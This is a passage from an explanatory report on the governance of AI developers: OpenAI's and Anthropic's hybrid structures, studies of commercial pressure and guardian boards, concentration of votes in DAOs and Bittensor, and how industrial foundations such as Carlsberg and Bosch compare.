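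Courts have done little to settle whether the separation is only cosmetic. Before Musk's case against OpenAI went to trial, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) described it as a critical test of whether hybrid structures can sustain public-interest commitments. The article expressed doubt that they can, on the grounds that mixing for-profit incentives with nonprofit oversight is incoherent. But the jury found only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not answer the question.

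### Does commercial pressure decide the hard cases?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, argues that it does. Her study for the AI Now Institute, a research group, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary corporation, Alphabet, while the other two have special structures. OpenAI's structure has also changed over time. If structure had a strong effect, the companies should behave differently, and OpenAI's behaviour should have changed as its structure did. Lévesque sets out each structure, compares it with the company's practices, and considers how outsiders could enforce the missions.

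She concludes that the companies differ in form but converge on for-profit goals, resolving "any tensions in favor of financial interest". She attributes this to the high cost of training and running models, which forces developers to keep raising money from investors who expect a return. Even with $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), the institute's summary of the study, concludes that structures meant to balance profit and responsibility "cannot withstand financial pressure", and that stock market listings will weaken them further.

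OpenAI's conduct gives some support to the view that the separation is only cosmetic. It gave up its profit caps when investors wanted conventional shares, and it dropped safety from its mission statement, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* points out.

### Are three companies enough?

Three companies are enough to show that structure alone does not guarantee good conduct, because even one company that put profit first despite an elaborate structure would be a counterexample.

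The claim that such structures cannot withstand financial pressure is much stronger, and evidence from three companies cannot support it. Alphabet is the only one without a special structure, but it also differs from the other two in many other ways. It is much older, for example, and can pay for AI with advertising profits. If it behaved much like OpenAI and Anthropic, structure might make no difference, or Alphabet's wealth might have eased the financial pressure that the other two needed their structures to resist.

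A larger sample would be hard to assemble because only four of 96 US AI start-ups put social interests into their corporate structure, according to Idris's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*. OpenAI and Anthropic also need unusually large amounts of money, so their experience may not apply to a developer that can fund itself from revenue.

Funding rounds and product launches are public, but a board's decision to delay a launch by two months may not be. A study of public conduct will therefore tend to find more cases where commercial pressure prevailed than cases where a board resisted it.

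In at least one hard case, investors did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI dropped its 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control after the attorneys general examined it and critics campaigned against it, even though investors had reportedly made billions of dollars conditional on the change. This counts against the claim that financial interest always wins. Much of the resistance came from outside the company, which fits Lévesque's narrower point that structure does not work alone.

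### What would Lévesque do about it?

Lévesque looks to shareholder activism and to securities law, which requires more disclosure from listed companies. Both are easier to use when a company is listed, because any member of the public can buy its shares and it risks a lawsuit if it misleads investors about its safety practices.

Activists could not win a vote at Anthropic without the founders, who hold 50.1% of the general vote. A lawsuit might be more promising. Delaware requires stockholders to hold a minimum amount of stock before they can sue over the balance between profit and mission. Listing cut that minimum from about $30 billion, at Anthropic's expected value, to $2 million. A pension fund or a small group of employees could meet the lower threshold, and the founders could not use their votes to stop the suit. The plaintiffs would still have to overcome courts' strong deference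 to directors' decisions.

Securities law is limited in a different way, because it protects investors and not the public. A company that openly told investors it would put profit first would not be misleading them. Companies might also respond to the threat of lawsuits by making fewer specific safety promises, which would leave everyone with less to enforce.

### What if the guardians have too much power?

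Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry about the opposite problem. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from investors and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. Fried and Reiter know of only one earlier case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board while Unilever owned it. According to their abstract on LexBlog, that experiment failed because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

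An owner can get around a subsidiary's refusal, as Unilever did with Ben & Jerry's. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The following year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there.

Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from one ice cream company, an even smaller sample than Lévesque's three AI developers. But their argument is a useful check on Lévesque's, because guardians cannot cost investors much if commercial pressure always prevails. Both arguments could be partly right if guardians rarely intervene in ordinary business but occasionally do something drastic, as OpenAI's board did in 2023. The public would then get little steady protection, and investors would still face a serious risk.

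### How concentrated are token votes?

Projects that issue tokens often respond to accusations of central control by pointing to their voters. Researchers can test this defense because blockchains record who holds the votes. In many DAOs, token holders can vote directly or delegate their votes to a representative.

The most recent figures come from *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026), which studied 54 DAOs and had delegate data for 52. In the median DAO, the largest delegate controlled 41.6% of the delegated votes, two delegates were enough for a majority, and the ten largest controlled 97.8%. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) found similar concentration in January 2023, when three or fewer addresses held a majority in half of the DAOs it covered.

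Madhwal and colleagues also looked at quorums, the minimum vote a proposal needs to be valid. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where they could make the calculation, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, although a quorum is supposed to stop a handful of people from deciding for everyone. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes put together, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated.

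Some of the concentration comes from the voting rules. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries, 36 of which require holders to register their tokens before they can vote. In 32 of those 36, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. At Uniswap, they had registered about 31%. Five DAOs let people register tokens that had not yet vested, meaning the recipients did not yet fully own them.

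Token ownership in Nouns, a DAO, is broad by the standards of the field, but nine holders still own half of the supply, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025).

These numbers show that few people decide, but those people may not be the founders. A large delegate may represent thousands of small holders who can withdraw their votes at any time. One person can also use several addresses, which would make the true concentration higher. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites more direct evidence from an analysis of 872 DAOs. Insiders such as project owners, developers and administrators had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.54% of them, or about 66. Researchers may have missed insiders who used unlabelled wallets, but the figure suggests that complete insider control is not the norm.

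Insiders may not need a majority of all tokens to win a vote, however, because turnout is low. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, average turnout was about 4.3% of the token supply. A founder who held 5% of the supply and normally abstained could outvote all the usual voters.

Token buyers do not seem to penalise concentrated voting power either. Across 28 DAOs, Madhwal and colleagues found no clear link between how concentrated the votes were and how much the market valued the token. The sample is small, but the finding gives founders little reason to expect that sharing power would raise the token's price.

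### Are AI tokens any different?

Most of this research covers financial and general blockchain projects. For AI, the best measurements are of Bittensor. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed 121,567 wallets across the network's 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake (the tokens that participants lock up). In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

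Validators with more stake have more influence over how the network scores AI work. Lui and Sun found that miners' pay was only weakly correlated with the quality scores of their work (0.1 to 0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but more strongly correlated with their stake (0.5 to 0.8). The planned governance system would also give large holders half of the reviewers' seats.

Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they have some interest in finding fault with Bittensor. Their data also end just before a major upgrade changed how the network values subnets. Older and larger subnets were less concentrated than new ones, so concentration may have fallen since.

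In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) asks more broadly whether AI tokens decentralize anything important. He compares the designs of ten tokens, including those of Bittensor, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean. Only Cortex runs its AI models mainly on a blockchain. The other nine rely mostly or entirely on ordinary computers and use the blockchain for tasks such as payments, access and records. Customers usually cannot verify that those computers ran the promised model. Mafrur concludes that many of these projects copy a centralized AI service and add token payments and voting.

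If token holders voted on a blockchain to retire a harmful model, whoever ran the computers would still have to switch it off. Running models on ordinary computers is sensible, though, because blockchains are far too slow for most AI. It becomes a problem for governance only when one company owns the computers or is the only one able to run the service.

Mafrur's study reviews designs and does not measure who holds the votes. In places it also relies on the projects' own accounts. For example, it describes Bittensor's decisions as made collectively by token holders, although the Triumvirate held the upgrade keys. This oversight in a critical review suggests that people can easily mistake a nominal division of power for a real one.

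### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

The best evidence for the defence comes from industrial foundations, an older kind of foundation that owns a controlling stake in an ordinary business. Their board members typically choose their own successors. The Danish brewer Carlsberg and the German engineering company Bosch both have such owners.

Studies have generally found that these companies perform about as well as others, although economic theory predicted that they would do badly because no owner gains personally from keeping the managers efficient. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School reviewed research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) and concluded that the model is financially sustainable and socially responsive.

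Stability is where the companies stand out. The table gives figures from Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*.

| | Foundation-owned companies | Comparable companies |
|---|---|---|
| Survive for 50 years | 60% | 10% |
| Survive for 100 years | 20% | 3% |
| Directors replaced each year | 13% | 18% |

Director replacement rates imply that a director stays for nearly eight years on average at a foundation-owned company, compared with five and a half at other companies. The foundation-owned companies' ownership was also 4.5 times as stable, and their returns fluctuated 25% less. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) tests some of these patterns on Danish data covering ownership, management, investment and financing.

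IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* also offers some evidence on social conduct. It describes a comparison across 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures and remained financially competitive.

These results do not prove that foundations cause companies to last. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if the company is already doing well. A company transferred at age 40 has already survived most of the way to 50, which would inflate the survival figures unless the researchers corrected for it. Ownership is also stable partly because many of these foundations exist to keep their shares. The Carlsberg Foundation, which has an obvious interest in the answer, funds research in this field, including the project *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation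 in Enterprise Foundations*.

Still, the evidence shows that a company can prosper under a self-appointed board with a stated purpose. It also fits poorly with Fried and Reiter's search for precedents. They could reply that industrial foundations usually have a large financial stake in the company, so a foundation that puts something ahead of profit gives up its own money. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake.

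### How AI foundations differ

An industrial foundation and its company usually have similar goals. The foundation wants the company to survive and pay dividends, which it can then give to science or the arts. An AI foundation, however, may have to stop its company from selling its most valuable product, and a record of long survival is weak evidence of whether a foundation would do that.

AI developers also need far more outside capital than the companies that industrial foundations usually own. Those companies tend to be mature and to finance themselves conservatively, so the foundation can keep its controlling stake for generations. OpenAI, by contrast, announced $110 billion of new investment in a single round. Each round gives investors another chance to ask for weaker restrictions, a negotiation that a brewer avoids if it pays for its expansion out of profit.

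Supervision also matters. Thomsen warns that successful foundation ownership needs "a climate of good governance that cannot be taken for granted", and treats foundation law and government supervision as part of how the model works. The OpenAI Foundation has comparable supervision, but Anthropic's trust does not, and a Cayman foundation company may not. Token projects that cite Carlsberg or Bosch as a model often copy the ownership structure without the supervision.

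### What distinguishes a working separation?

A foundation needs four things to be able to resist a company. It needs directors whom the company cannot choose or dismiss, and enough money to keep operating if the company stops paying. It needs a way to learn about problems without relying on the managers who caused them. And someone outside the group must be able to go to court if the foundation neglects its purpose. The table compares three of the bodies described earlier on these four points.

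| Feature | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust | World Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | Two of 11 have no vote on the company's board | Trustees have no financial stake, but consult the company when choosing successors | The founders are not among the named directors; who appoints them is not public |
| Own funds | Very large, but mostly in OpenAI shares | None | Token sales, which depend on the company's products |
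| Access to information | A contractual right to research, models and staff | A right to ask, which Anthropic can sometimes refuse | Its contracts with the company are private |
| Outside enforcer | Two attorneys general | None with a duty to the public | No publicly named supervisor |

The features depend on one another. Independent directors who lack information will probably approve what management shows them, and even well-informed directors may keep quiet if they depend on the company for their budget. An outside enforcer is perhaps the most valuable of the four features because it can demand the other three, as the attorneys general did in part at OpenAI.

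Even a foundation with all four might never use its power, so a recorded refusal is better evidence than any of them. A recorded refusal is a decision against the company's wishes, with the reasons written down at the time, that the company then obeyed. Stokel-Walker similarly distinguishes between having a legal right to intervene and exercising it. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but its decision lasted four days. The Tezos Foundation resisted its project's founders for months, which showed that it was truly separate but did serious harm to everyone waiting for the network.

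A lack of refusals is harder to interpret. Trustees who never object may be powerless, or managers may be dropping plans they expect the trustees to reject. Smaller interventions would help distinguish these cases. A committee that asked for three more weeks of testing and got them has influenced the company, even if it has never blocked a release.

OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish a yearly count of the releases that these bodies reviewed, delayed, changed or stopped, without revealing trade secrets. If either company still reported no delayed, changed or stopped releases after several years, the critics would have a much stronger case, especially if its models had caused serious incidents in that time.
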